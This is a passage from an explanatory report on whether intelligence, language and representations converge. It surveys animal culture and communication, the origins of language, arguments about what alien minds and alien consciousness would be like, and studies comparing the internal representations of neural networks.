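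In both 2024 experiments, people supplied the invention, and the animals did not go on to improve it. Homing pigeons did improve their routes, and pairs in which experimenters kept replacing one bird found efficient routes faster than fixed pairs or single birds did. But as Bridges and colleagues point out, one pigeon could in theory have found the final route by itself. No animal experiment has clearly shown a skill improving over generations until no individual could have invented it. Even if this is rare, the abilities to improve a skill over generations and to learn one that no individual could have invented may each be common.

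### Combined calls and whale song

Language helps people pass on things that are hard to learn by watching, such as where to find water in a once-in-a-lifetime drought. It can do this because speakers combine a limited number of words into an unlimited number of sentences. According to Crockford, Wittig and Girard-Buttoz (2026), in *Utterance evolution*, many birds and mammals also combine calls, but most species have only a few combinations, usually of two calls. So far, only humans are known to combine meanings freely enough to produce unlimited new messages.

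Recent work on bonobos seemed to narrow this gap. Berthet (2025), in *Bonobo vocal communication and the evolution of compositionality*, distinguishes two ways of combining meanings. A "blond dancer" is both blond and a dancer, so the meanings add up. A "bad dancer" need not be a bad person, because the meaning of "bad" depends on "dancer". Linguists call the second kind nontrivial compositionality, and Berthet, Surbeck and Townsend (2025), in *Extensive compositionality in the vocal system of bonobos*, reported it in the wild. For 735 calls and call combinations from 30 animals, they recorded which of 336 features were present, such as what the caller was doing and how others responded. They treated calls made in similar circumstances as similar in meaning. By this measure, a high hoot followed by a low hoot meant more than the two hoots did separately. In the University of Zurich's *Bonobos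 combine calls*, Simon Townsend infers that human ancestors were already combining meanings at least 7 million years ago.

Wartel, Lind and colleagues (2026), in *Structure without semantics*, ran the same kind of analysis on random data that contained no meaning. Such a test should give a false positive about 5% of the time, but it did so in 34.5% of simulations, and in 84.3% when the simulated data had the same gaps as the real data. The team then devised a test that avoids this problem by shuffling the labels that identify each call. In 26% of shuffles, the shuffled labels separated the calls at least as well as the real ones. Bonobos may still combine meanings, but the original study is not good evidence that they do, and the inference about human ancestors loses its main support.

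Even when an animal does pair two calls, the pair may not be a phrase. Japanese tits mob a predator when they hear an alert call followed by a call that summons other birds. *Compositionality in human and animal communication* discusses a simpler explanation, in which the birds hear the calls as two separate messages from the same caller and respond to both.

Humpback whales learn their songs from one another. *Whale song shows language-like statistical structure* (Arnon, Kirby and colleagues, 2025) looked for patterns in eight years of recordings from New Caledonia. It divided the songs with a method based on how babies find words in speech, where the next sound is easier to predict within a word than across the boundary between two words. The resulting units followed Zipf's law, under which the most common item occurs twice as often as the second most common and three times as often as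 the third. All known human languages follow the same law, according to *Whale song follows the same pattern as human language* (Allen, Garland and colleagues).

This does not mean that the songs have meanings like sentences, and it is unknown whether the whales notice these units. The pattern may come from learning. In an experiment described in *Cultural Transmission Promotes the Emergence of Statistical Properties That Support Language Learning*, people reproduced sequences made by earlier participants, over ten "generations", without using them to communicate. The first sequences were random, but common units became shorter than rare ones, as in real languages. Some features of language may therefore be likely to arise wherever animals learn long sequences from one another, whether or not the sequences mean anything.

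### One change or many

In *Why Only Us* (2016), the computer scientist Robert Berwick and the linguist Noam Chomsky trace human grammar to a single operation called Merge, which joins two items into a unit that it can then join to something else, without limit. Sentences therefore have a hierarchy as well as an order. In "instinctively, birds that fly swim", the word "instinctively" belongs with "swim", although "fly" is closer to it. Berwick and Chomsky see no halfway stage between having such an operation and lacking it. They propose that a slight rewiring of the brain produced Merge in one person, probably between 200,000 and 60,000 years ago. That person would have had nobody to talk to, so they suggest that Merge first spread because it improved thinking.

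Gradual accounts divide language into abilities that could have evolved at different times. Crockford and colleagues propose four transitions, in which animals begin to combine signals more flexibly, then learn shared combinations from one another, then find more ways for one signal to alter the meaning of another, and finally organise signals by rules of order or hierarchy. Each stage could be useful before the next evolved. Kanzi, a bonobo raised among people, may illustrate an intermediate stage. *A bounded hierarchy framework for the evolution of syntax* reports that he could distinguish a request to put oil in a tomato from one to put a tomato in oil, which requires attention to word order. He apparently struggled with hierarchy.

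In 2020 Bart de Boer and colleagues calculated that a series of mutations with moderate benefits is more probable overall than a single mutation with a very large benefit. The single mutation is more likely to spread once it appears, but it is much less likely to appear. Every human population today has full language. Because human populations had begun to separate by 135,000 years ago, Shigeru Miyagawa and colleagues argued in 2025 that the capacity for language must be at least that old. This would exclude the later part of Berwick and Chomsky's range of dates, unless the capacity spread between populations afterwards through interbreeding.

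It is unclear how much luck the evolution of language required, whether it arose through a single mutation or gradually. A single mutation might have been a fluke, or it might have been bound to occur eventually in a species whose brain was ready for it. Gradual evolution might be easy, or each stage might require an unusual way of life. Biologists can compare the brains of birds, octopuses and mammals, but they have no second language-using lineage to compare with ours.

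### A language made by children

Children can develop a language without being given one. Until the late 1970s, most deaf people in Nicaragua grew up apart from one another and communicated through gestures they had worked out with their families. In 1977 a school in Managua brought about 50 deaf children together, and within a few years several hundred were attending it or a vocational school nearby. The teachers concentrated on spoken Spanish and lip-reading, with little success. Among themselves, the children turned their gestures into a shared system of signs, and younger children who learned it made it more regular. It is now known as Nicaraguan Sign Language.

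In 2004 Ann Senghas, Sotaro Kita and Aslı Özyürek asked 30 Nicaraguan signers from three age groups to describe a cartoon in which a cat rolls down a steep street. The oldest signers usually showed the rolling and the descent in one movement, much as hearing Nicaraguans do when they gesture. Younger signers more often made one sign for rolling and then another for going down. They had divided the event into parts they could reuse in other sentences, although nobody had taught them to.

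Deaf children who grow up among hearing people without a sign language invent gestures with some grammatical structure, but not a full language. In Nicaragua, developing a full sign language seems to have required a community and several waves of learners, each building on what the last had made. This makes the language a small example of cumulative culture.

This does not show that another species would create a language in the same situation. The children had human brains and had grown up among people who talked, gestured and expected replies. In the notation used earlier for bacteria, P(O | A) is high when A is a large group of human children, but we cannot infer from this how likely evolution was to produce A. Chimpanzees also live in groups and learn from one another, but no group has developed a comparable language, and chimpanzees have not acquired one through teaching either. Nim,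 a chimpanzee in a sign-language project of the 1970s, learned about 125 signs, but his combinations did not grow longer and more complex as a child's do.

### How much of human thought depends on culture and language

If language and cumulative culture were accidents, evolution could still have produced animals that recognise objects, remember places and learn flexibly, as birds and octopuses do. People can also retain some more advanced reasoning after losing language. In 2005 Rosemary Varley and colleagues described three men with brain damage who could no longer understand grammar. The men could not reliably tell who did what in a sentence about a man and a lion, yet they could solve subtraction problems, where the order of the numbers matters. But they had learned arithmetic before they lost their grammar, so people may still need language to acquire such skills.

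The ability to grasp exact numbers probably depends on culture. In 2008 Michael Frank and colleagues worked with speakers of Pirahã, an Amazonian language that has no words for exact numbers. The speakers could lay out as many objects as they saw, but made mistakes when they had to remember the quantity. In 2011 Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues found a similar difficulty among deaf Nicaraguan adults who had never learned a sign language. These adults used money and lived among people who counted, but could not reliably match quantities greater than three.

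Language may also help people reason about other minds. In 2009 Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas reported that older users of Nicaraguan Sign Language, who had few signs for ideas such as thinking and knowing, were worse than younger users at predicting what a person with a mistaken belief would do. Over the next two years the older signers learned more of these signs, and their predictions improved. The groups were small. Some apes also seem to anticipate what a mistaken person will do, so language may strengthen this ability without being its source.

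Science, law and written mathematics depend much more clearly on cumulative culture. A modern child who grew up without other people's knowledge would have the brain to learn calculus but would not invent it. Culture also supplies some motives. People would feel hunger, fear and attachment to their children without it, but they could not want to prove a theorem or win an election. A species that never developed cumulative culture might therefore see the world much as people do and share their basic drives, but lack most human knowledge and many human aims, including nearly everything that language models learn from human writing.

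## What alien minds should be expected to be like

Crows, octopuses and bees evolved some of the same mental abilities, so animals on other planets may well evolve them too. People who imagine intelligent aliens usually go further and picture a whole creature, often an upright one with a large head and nimble hands. One of the best-known scientific defences of that picture is the proposal that a dinosaur might have evolved a humanlike body if its lineage had not gone extinct.

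### The dinosauroid and the bundling fallacy

In 1982 the palaeontologist Dale Russell and the model maker Ron Séguin asked what might have become of *Stenonychosaurus*, a small two-legged dinosaur from Canada, if its descendants had survived and evolved brains as large for their bodies as ours. The animal already had a large brain for a dinosaur, forward-facing eyes and, Russell thought, fingers that could grasp. They made a life-size sculpture of a "dinosauroid" that stands upright on flat feet and has scaly skin, three-fingered hands, human-like shoulders and buttocks, and almost no tail.

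Russell reasoned that the large skull needed to hold the dinosauroid's brain would sit best on a short neck above an upright trunk, and that an upright animal could walk efficiently, throw things and use tools. He later suggested that the human form might be "a target that is easy for natural selection to hit". But he took his reasons from research on human ancestors, and Naish and Tattersdill (2021) argue in *Art, Anatomy, and the Stars* that a bias towards the human shape drove the design. Even the estimate of brain size came from comparing the model's skull with a small woman's. Relative to body size, the dinosauroid's brain would be about 22 times as large as a typical bird's, compared with about 17 times for a human and 3 times for a macaw.

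In *Dinosauroid at nearly 40 years old*, Naish points out that humans owe their shape to earlier primates, which already had broad chests, flat feet, short faces and grasping fingers. A descendant of *Stenonychosaurus* would have started with a horizontal back and a long tail. The artist C. M. Kösemen has since designed an intelligent dinosaur that keeps its horizontal body and its feathers and handles objects with its jaws. New Caledonian crows, which also descend from two-legged dinosaurs, make hooked tools with their beaks and have never evolved a human posture.

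Every species combines traits that evolution might well produce again with accidents of its own ancestry. When people expect to find the whole combination on other planets, they commit what Powell, speaking to Carroll, called the bundling fallacy. In *From Humanoids to Heptapods*, Powell finds it even in *Arrival*, a film whose aliens are not humanoid. They have seven limbs but otherwise closely resemble octopuses and squid, down to the suckers and the ink. Powell thinks complex brains and eyes may be likely to evolve again, but sees no reason to expect them to come with suckers, upright walking or a jointed outer skeleton.

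Comparing lineages can show which traits can occur without each other. People, crows and octopuses solve problems with hands, beaks and suckered arms, so problem-solving does not require any one of these. This method fails for traits that only humans have. Humans have science, religion and jokes, and with no second scientific species to study, we cannot tell whether science can occur without the other two. Anyone who assumes that aliens with radio telescopes would also laugh is assuming that these mental traits go together, much as Russell assumed that a large brain goes with an upright body.

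### Conway Morris's case for one kind of mind

Conway Morris expects much more of the human bundle to recur. According to Naish and Tattersdill, he has endorsed the dinosauroid more fully than most scientists. In his lecture *Eyes to See, Brains to Think*, Conway Morris (2024) notes that camera eyes have evolved at least seven times, once in a jellyfish, and he is confident that any alien astronomers would have them too. He thinks the other senses also converge, from smell to echolocation, and that different animals perceive the world in fundamentally equivalent ways. He therefore suggests that there may be only one "mentality" deeper in the nervous system, in which case minds would be the same wherever they evolved. He adds that the play, song and toolmaking of crows suggest that sentience is an inevitable result of evolution.

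The argument is stronger for eyes than for minds, because the physics of light allows only a few ways to form a sharp image. Box jellyfish have camera eyes but no brain, and octopuses have eyes much like ours but keep most of their neurons in their arms. Similar sense organs may well favour similar abilities, such as telling objects apart, but these are only part of a mind. Crows are also distant relatives of ours, and their brains share many inherited parts with ours.

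### Lineweaver's objection

In *Paleontological Tests*, Lineweaver (2007) argues mainly from shared ancestry against expecting humanlike intelligence elsewhere. He begins with a graph of relative brain size rising over the past 200 million years, which believers in a trend towards intelligence often cite. His similar graph of nose length rises just as convincingly towards the elephant. If we choose a trait because it is extreme in one living species, that species' ancestors will almost always seem to have been heading towards it. Brains and noses stayed about the same size in most other lineages.

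Brains also grew in some lineages after they separated from ours, including those of birds and dolphins. Lineweaver denies that these cases are independent. The last common ancestor of dolphins and humans lived about 85 million years ago and already had a head, a small brain and a set of genes that had been modifying brains for about 500 million years. He compares these genes to toggle switches. Thousands of species inherited the same switches, so some species were bound to use them in the same way. He estimates that the lineages that evolved eyes separately have been separate for only about 12% of life's history. Aliens would share none of that history, so we could learn almost nothing about them from the fact that dolphins and humans both evolved large brains.

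In this report's terms, Lineweaver thinks that Conway Morris and others who see a trend towards intelligence have mistaken parallelism for convergence. He is probably right about dolphins and humans. But the figure of 12% overstates the problem, because for most of the other 88% there were no animals, let alone eyes or brains. The strength of his objection depends on how much of the relevant machinery the last common ancestor had. According to Powell, the ancestor that vertebrates shared with octopuses and insects probably had no centralised brain. The objection is therefore weaker for octopuses than for dolphins, although octopuses and humans did inherit neurons and many of the genes that build them.

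Lineweaver uses the head as his test case. He finds heads on only one of about 60 branches in a family tree of life, the animals. Plants and fungi, the nearest relatives of animals on that tree, show no tendency to evolve heads. He concludes that heads arose once, in a species that lived 600 to 700 million years ago. If humanlike intelligence requires a head, it may depend on the same chance event.

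However, most of the 60 branches are single-celled microbes, which cannot have heads, and plants and fungi mostly stay in one place. A head is useful to an animal that moves forwards because it puts the mouth and sense organs at the end that reaches food and danger first. Only animals became large and mobile in this way, so the tree is evidence that such organisms evolved once, but we can't use it to estimate how often they would go on to evolve heads.

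Whether heads evolved once or several times among animals depends on what counts as a head. Insects, octopuses and vertebrates may all have inherited a front end with a mouth and a few sense organs, in which case Lineweaver is right that their heads have a single origin. But if a head must also contain a complex brain, heads probably evolved several times. Lineweaver links the first heads to the neural crest and placodes, embryonic tissues that help build vertebrate heads but that insects lack. He also concedes that the first animals with heads may have prevented other lineages from evolving them. His example is some evidence that animals were a fluke, but much weaker evidence that brains were a fluke once animals existed.

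Lineweaver's case is stronger for technology. Dolphins have had large brains for about 20 million years without building a radio telescope, but living under water without hands would make that difficult. The astronomer Carl Sagan argued in 1995 that there might be many routes to a species that builds telescopes, each unlikely but with a substantial combined probability. Those routes may exist, though nobody has found a second one. Lineweaver replies that only one species on Earth builds telescopes, which is a poor basis for expecting others elsewhere.

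### Minsky on what aliens and humans would share

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, thought that if we met a species able to build spacecraft, we could learn to talk with it, assuming it wanted to cooperate. *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (Minsky, 1985) gives two reasons why such aliens would think in ways we could follow.

Minsky's first reason was that every mind has limited time, space and materials. To manage them, it has to represent objects, causes and goals. A scene with 50 features, each present or absent, has 2⁵⁰, or about a quadrillion, possible combinations. A mind that took in each scene as an undivided whole would almost never meet the same one twice, so it could not learn from experience. If it divides scenes into objects, it can recognise a familiar object in a new place. It can also divide a hard problem into smaller ones and solve each with the same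 machinery. He expected any intelligent alien to plan in this way, though he admitted he could not prove it.

Minsky's second reason, which he called the sparseness principle, is that some useful ideas are so simple that nothing else of similar simplicity does the same job, so any search will find them first. He and his student Daniel Bobrow tested this on Turing machines, imaginary computers that follow a short list of rules for reading and writing symbols. They started with the shortest lists and worked through a few thousand. Most of the machines stopped, erased their data or repeated the same steps for ever. The few that did anything interesting all repeatedly made a string of symbols longer by one, which is in effect counting.

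Arithmetic is also hard to change slightly. If we make 139 and 145 the same number, then 6 must equal 0, and 4 plus 5 must equal 3. This is the arithmetic of a clock with six hours, and it is useless for counting a herd. Minsky concluded that anything that resembles arithmetic either is arithmetic or is vastly more complicated. If aliens count at all, their numbers should be the same as ours.

The Turing machine experiment is suggestive, but what counts as simple depends partly on the basic operations available. In the computer soups described earlier, self-copying programs arose readily in one programming language and never in another. People can also live without exact numbers, as speakers of Pirahã do. Minsky's argument is therefore more convincing for a civilisation with engineers, who could hardly manage without arithmetic, than for intelligent animals in general.

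Minsky's argument covers number, cause and planning, along with basic ideas about trade. It implies that aliens would have goals but doesn't specify which ones. He accepted that sparseness must fail for complicated ideas, which can have many variants, and that very advanced aliens might care about things we could not understand. The computer scientist John McCarthy had made a similar distinction in *Notes on Intelligence in the Universe* (1977). He expected alien intelligence to resemble ours because similar problems require similar methods, but he thought alien motives might be very different, since many human motives have nothing to do with surviving in a technological culture.

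Humour and morals, which Minsky does not discuss, both look like ideas with many variants. A joke usually depends on what a particular audience expects, fears or finds embarrassing. Morals may depend on how a species reproduces. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin suggested that if people grew up under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. A few rules, such as returning favours, might be simple and useful enough to recur in any species that cooperates on large projects, though two such species could still disagree about who deserves favours.

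### The Copernican argument about consciousness

Aliens could count and plan without having any experiences. In *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, the philosophers Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026) argue that we should assume aliens do have experiences unless we find a reason for doubt. Their argument applies to "behaviourally sophisticated" species, which can pursue goals, communicate and cooperate in ways about as complex as humans can. This definition covers only behaviour, so it leaves open whether such a species is conscious.

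Copernicus removed Earth from the centre of the universe, and astronomers now assume by default that our position is not special. Schwitzgebel and Pober extend this principle to consciousness. They argue that we would be extraordinarily lucky if thousands of species built spacecraft and wrote poetry but only humans felt anything, so it is more reasonable to assume that we are typical.

Pober and Schwitzgebel, in *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, use this principle to argue that consciousness is not confined to Earth's biochemistry. The argument has three premises:

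1. At least 1,000 behaviourally sophisticated species exist at some time in the observable universe.
2. These species consist of substantially different materials.
3. Some of the species made of different materials are conscious.

Their first premise requires only one such species per billion galaxies. They cite a survey whose median scientific estimate was more than one civilisation per galaxy, but the article reporting the survey, by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, concludes that intelligent life is probably very rare.

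The second premise comes from chemistry. Life on Earth builds its proteins from 20 amino acids, but the same few elements could supply about 10⁵⁴ different sets, and thousands of those already examined would work about as well by some measures. In sulphuric acid, which forms the clouds of Venus, living things might use much more silicon, although carbon would almost certainly still have to form the backbone of their molecules. These examples make the premise plausible, but it requires little, because Pober and Schwitzgebel's definition already counts an animal with different amino acids as made of a substantially different material. Consciousness in such an animal would be much less surprising than consciousness in a computer.

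The third premise depends on the Copernican principle. They say we would be strikingly lucky to be conscious if only 2% of the sophisticated species were, but less so if 20% were. They therefore suppose that at least 200 of the 1,000 are conscious. They find it unlikely that all 200 would share our chemistry, because nobody has shown that other chemistries would cause an important deficit.

The most serious difficulty is that only conscious beings can notice that they are conscious. Suppose there are 1,000 sophisticated species, and either all of them are conscious or only one is. The observation selection effect arises again here, because everyone who asks whether they are conscious will be conscious on either hypothesis, so our own consciousness favours neither. If we had instead picked a species at random and found it conscious, this would favour the first hypothesis by 1,000 to 1.

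Schwitzgebel and Pober reply that we can count every behaviourally sophisticated species as an observer, conscious or not. This restores the odds of 1,000 to 1, but only for people who agree that they might have belonged to an unconscious species, and a sceptic has no obvious reason to accept that. The self-indication assumption, which favours hypotheses with more conscious observers, would also restore these odds, but many people reject it for the reasons given above.

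Part of the argument does not depend on luck. If two species behave in equally sophisticated ways and only one is conscious, something ought to explain the difference. Philosophers such as Ned Block and Rosa Cao have argued that a silicon chip could not duplicate everything a neuron does, which may be good reason to doubt that a computer could have exactly human experiences. Pober and Schwitzgebel agree but point out that this does not rule out other kinds of experience in other materials. It is therefore arbitrary to restrict consciousness to Earth's chemistry, though we can't infer from this how many alien species are conscious.

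Schwitzgebel and Pober make an exception for systems that people design to imitate the outward signs of consciousness. They include current language models, because the models' humanlike output comes mainly from training to match human text. That output is therefore not good evidence that the models have experiences, though it does not prove that they have none.

### Artificial aliens

In 2003 the historian of astronomy Steven Dick proposed that most intelligence in the universe may be artificial. Humans built the first radio telescopes in the 1930s and had capable AI within a century. If a typical civilisation lasts a million years and machines take over from their makers after the first thousand, anyone who detects it at a random moment has a 99.9% chance of finding machines. This conclusion depends on machines taking over and on civilisations typically surviving long afterwards. If civilisations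 usually collapse within a few centuries of inventing radio, most of those we could detect might still be biological.

Minsky's argument would apply to machines as well, since they too have limited time and materials. Their motives would be harder to predict, because they need not include hunger, fear or attachment to relatives. Those motives would depend on what the builders wanted and how well they built it in. Schwitzgebel and Pober think that alien probes would more likely be built to explore and repair themselves than to imitate anyone, so they would tentatively assume that sophisticated ones are conscious. They disagree about whether the chips in today's computers can support consciousness. Pober would assume that they cannot until someone gives a reason to think they can, while Schwitzgebel is more open to the possibility.

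### Alien values and the cost of human extinction

What aliens would value matters to longtermists, who give great weight to how the distant future goes. Many of them consider human extinction far worse than a disaster that kills almost everyone, because extinction would also prevent all the good that later generations might do across the galaxy. Maxime Riché questions the assumption that nobody else would do that good in *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* (2025). If humanity died out, other civilisations might eventually use much of the space that our descendants would have used.

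We can write the long-term loss from extinction as

Loss = R(h − fa)

where R is the amount of resources humanity would have used, f is the fraction of them that aliens would use instead, and h and a are the average value that humans and aliens would create from each unit. Suppose that f is 0.8. If aliens would use the resources as well as we would, extinction loses 20% of the value. If they would do half as well, it loses 60%, and if what they created were worthless, it loses everything. If they would cause great suffering, the loss is more than 100%, because humanity would also have kept them out. If no aliens ever come close enough, f is zero and their values make no difference.

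Riché assumes that humanity is not special, so a and h are about equal until we learn otherwise. If so, preventing nuclear war and engineered pandemics would do much less for the long-term future than longtermists usually suppose. The calculation leaves out the people alive today, whose deaths no alien civilisation could make up for.

One reader asked whether releasing a misaligned AI, one with aims its makers did not intend, would then be just as acceptable. Riché answered that aliens also have a chance of giving their own AI good values. The average alien civilisation is therefore comparable to humanity, whose future might go well or badly, rather than to an AI that has already gone wrong. A misaligned AI might also spread through space and leave less room for anyone else.

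The main disagreement is about the standard for judging a future. If there are moral truths that intelligent beings tend to discover, as they discover arithmetic, aliens may be as likely as humans to act on them. If values are products of each species' history, humans are likely to do better than aliens by human standards, and Riché's assumption of equality is hard to defend for anyone who judges by those standards. The evidence from evolution supports shared methods more than shared aims, which is a reason to expect a to be lower than h.

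The gap between human and alien values may be smaller than it first appears. Human values have changed greatly in a few thousand years, and in a million years our descendants might have values quite unlike ours. The claim that humans are unusually compassionate is based on comparisons with other animals on Earth, but any species that builds spacecraft must be able to cooperate on a large scale. Competition might also make civilisations more alike, since those that want to expand will occupy more of space than those that stay at home. But two civilisations that both want to expand could still do very different things with the planets they reach.

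## Whether neural networks and brains arrive at the same representations

Two species that share arithmetic might still represent the world differently. Researchers have no alien brains to study, but they can record everything that happens inside a neural network and compare it with another network or with a human brain. If very different systems represent the world in similar ways, it is somewhat more likely that aliens would also represent it that way.

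A network converts each input into a long list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. A network trained on photographs will usually put two pictures of dogs close together and a picture of a bridge further away. We can't compare these numbers directly between networks, because one network may have more units than another or use them differently. Researchers therefore compare the distances between points. Two networks have similar representations if they put the same things close together.

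### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that neural networks' representations become more alike as the networks become more capable, even if one network learns from pictures and another from text. Under this hypothesis, networks would converge on a single statistical model of the world that produced the data. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows on the wall. Photographs and sentences are like shadows cast by the same events, and a good enough learner might reconstruct the events from either.

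Huh and colleagues suggest three causes of convergence. First, every task rules out some representations, so fewer remain for a network that has to do many tasks. Brightness could be enough to sort photographs into day and night, for example, but not to name the objects in them as well. Second, if a best representation exists, a larger network is more likely to be able to express it. This assumes that one representation is best for every system, which critics dispute. Third, training tends to find simple solutions among those that fit the data, which makes large networks less likely to use their extra capacity in needlessly complicated ways.

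They also give a mathematical argument for an idealised world. In this world, separate events happen one after another, and each sense records every event without losing anything. A learner notices which observations tend to occur close together in time. It then places them so that the similarity of any two, a and b, is

similarity(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant

where P(a, b) is the probability that they occur together. Suppose that thunder and lightning each occur in 1% of moments and occur together in 0.5%. They then coincide 50 times as often as they would by chance, and the logarithm of 50 is about 3.9. These frequencies belong to the events themselves, so a learner that has only pictures and a learner that has only words should arrive at the same similarities.

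The argument holds strictly only if the senses lose no information, and all real senses lose some. Words may not convey what it is like to watch a total eclipse, for example, and it is hard to draw a belief in free speech. Huh and colleagues accept this limit and suggest that networks would converge only as far as their inputs carry the same information. Colour seems to be one area where the inputs overlap. Networks trained only on text arrange colour words roughly as human perception arranges colours, and a similar arrangement emerges from how often colours appear together in photographs.

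### Measuring the overlap of neighbours

To compare networks that process images with networks that process text, Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. They measured similarity as follows:

1. Choose one item, such as a photograph of a lighthouse and its caption.
2. In the vision network, find the 10 pictures closest to the lighthouse picture.
3. In the language network, find the 10 captions closest to the lighthouse caption.
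4. Count the items that are on both lists, and divide by 10.
5. Repeat this for every item and take the average.

A score of 1 would mean that both networks gave every item the same 10 neighbours. Two unrelated networks would still share a few by chance. In a set of 1,000 items, each item has 999 possible neighbours, so each neighbour on the vision network's list has a 10/999 chance of also being on the language network's list. Their expected score is therefore about 0.01, or one shared neighbour for every ten items.

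The highest scores were about 0.16, which is 16 times chance, but the two lists still shared fewer than two neighbours out of ten. Better language models tended to score higher, as did vision networks that learned from captions as well as pictures. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 indicates strong similarity obscured by noise or a large difference still to be explained.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 vision networks on 19 test tasks. The networks that did well on more of the tasks had more similar representations, while the weaker ones differed more from one another.

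### Correcting for chance

Other measures compare the whole arrangement of points. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses the similarity of every pair of items, including unrelated pairs such as an orange and a politician. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger networks can score higher on such measures even when they have nothing in common.

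One reason is width, the number of coordinates each point has. With many coordinates and few items, some patterns in one network will match patterns in the other by chance. The CKA score expected by chance grows roughly in proportion to the number of coordinates divided by the number of items.

The other reason is that deeper networks offer more chances for an accidental match. Networks process an input in a series of layers, and nobody knows in advance which layers of two networks correspond, so researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 12 layers each give 144 comparisons, while two with 40 layers each give 1,600, and the best of 1,600 accidental matches will usually be better than the best of 144.

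Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the data. They pair the pictures with captions at random and repeat the whole calculation, including the search for the best layers. After many shuffles, they find the score c that random pairings exceed only about 5% of the time. The corrected version of a real score s is then

(s − c) / (1 − c)

or zero if s is below c. If the real score is 0.50 and c is 0.40, for example, the corrected score is only about 0.17.

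Across 204 pairs of vision and language networks, CKA's correlation with the capability of the language model was 0.86 before the correction and 0.45 after it. The correlation for another measure of the whole arrangement fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For the overlap of neighbours, it stayed near 0.85, as one might expect, because the chance level of that measure does not depend on the networks' width.

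Gröger and colleagues concluded that capable networks converge on which things they place near each other, but not on the overall arrangement. They named this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student. It is a weaker claim than the original Platonic hypothesis, because two networks with the same arrangement must also have the same neighbours, but not vice versa.

### What the networks have in common

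Two studies from the autumn of 2026 questioned this conclusion. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) pointed out that CKA, unlike neighbour overlap, covers the whole set of items and takes account of exact distances. The paper therefore introduced a measure that covers the whole set but ignores exact distances. For each network, the measure finds the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the items. It then counts the links that two networks have in common.

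All 204 pairs of networks shared more links than chance would produce, and more capable networks generally shared more. You and colleagues then gave each shared neighbour or link less credit the more its length differed between the two networks. The credit was e^(−m/τ), where m is the difference between the logarithms of the two lengths and τ sets how much mismatch to tolerate:

| τ | Credit if lengths differ by 10% | Neighbour score that remained | Link score that remained |
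|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39% | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | Under 0.01% | 5.8% | 5.5% |

A stricter rule lowers any score, so the fall in the last two columns is expected. It is more informative that scores also rose less steeply with capability as the rule became stricter. Judging by the figures, the lengths typically differed by roughly 15% to 20%. This is larger than it may sound, because distances between items often vary little in spaces with so many dimensions. You and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which things are related, both across the whole set and among close neighbours, but much less on exact distances.

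In October, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, challenged both this result and the earlier correction. The shortest set of links always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. These nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links that vision and language networks shared, so the new measure mostly repeats the old one and is weak evidence about the whole arrangement.

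Shi and colleagues also showed that the shuffling correction can itself remove a trend. The chance level of CKA varies between layers, and the threshold c depends on the layers where it is highest. If that chance level rises faster with model size than the real score does, the corrected score falls as models get larger. In the LLaMA family of language models, the correction changed the correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85, although the family had only three sizes. In the Pythia family, the correlation fell only from 0.93 to 0.89. When Shi and colleagues compared layers chosen in advance, the trend kept its direction after correction in all four families they tested.

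This leaves global convergence open, but it doesn't restore the original claim. The trends also depended on how the researchers scaled the numbers before comparing them. With a different standard scaling method, the trend in one family reversed for both CKA and neighbour overlap.

Shi and colleagues tested whether vision and language networks rank all distances between items in the same order and only stretch them differently. Such stretching explained only about 0.1% of the mismatch beyond what a simple change of scale explained, so the networks differ in which items they place closer together.

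### Coarse agreement and fine disagreement

In a set of only 1,024 pictures, an item's nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it. If the set contains only a few vehicles, both networks will list them as neighbours of a car. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, searched for neighbours in much larger sets. With millions of items, a vision network can find another car photographed from the same angle, while a language network finds a caption about the same model of car. The two networks then list different neighbours, though both are sensible.

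When each item's list of nearest neighbours held 10 items, the overlap between a vision network's lists and a language network's fell from 0.135 in the original set to 0.008 in a set of 15 million. Pairs of vision networks and pairs of language networks still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger sets, so a large set does not by itself prevent agreement. When each list instead held 1% of the set, the score for vision and language remained stable.

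Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of this fall to a change of scale, because the closest 10 items out of 15 million are a much more exclusive group than the closest 10 out of 1,024. They found a similar fall in their own tests, where each doubling of the set cut the overlap between vision and language models by about a third but barely changed the overlap between language models that differed only in their random starting point. The two teams' results are compatible. Vision and language networks have similar representations of broad categories but not of finer distinctions.

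Poor captions explain only part of the disagreement between vision and language networks. Koepke and colleagues had Google's Gemini model write captions of up to 500 words for a standard collection of photographs. Longer captions improved agreement, but only up to somewhere between 100 and 250 words. Using a measure based on the order of all distances, the researchers found that vision and language networks were only 51% to 58% as similar as two vision networks were to each other. Different language models also ordered the items within a category in much the same way as one another, so their disagreement with vision networks is not just noise.

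It is also unclear whether similarity will keep rising with capability. The tests by Gröger and You used language models from 2023 or earlier, which are far weaker than those of 2026. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 models, including newer ones, on the original set. The newer models partly continued the trend when ranked by how well they predicted text, but their similarity to vision networks levelled off when they were ranked by their scores on tests of reasoning and knowledge. The researchers did not pair the newer models with more capable vision networks, which might have changed the result.

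Even close agreement would not prove that networks had learned how the world is organised. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that two networks with similar internal structure may have picked up the same misleading correlation. For example, if most photographs of cows show grass and most captions about cows mention fields, an image network and a text network could both place cows near meadows in their representations without having learned much about cows.

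### Comparisons with the human brain

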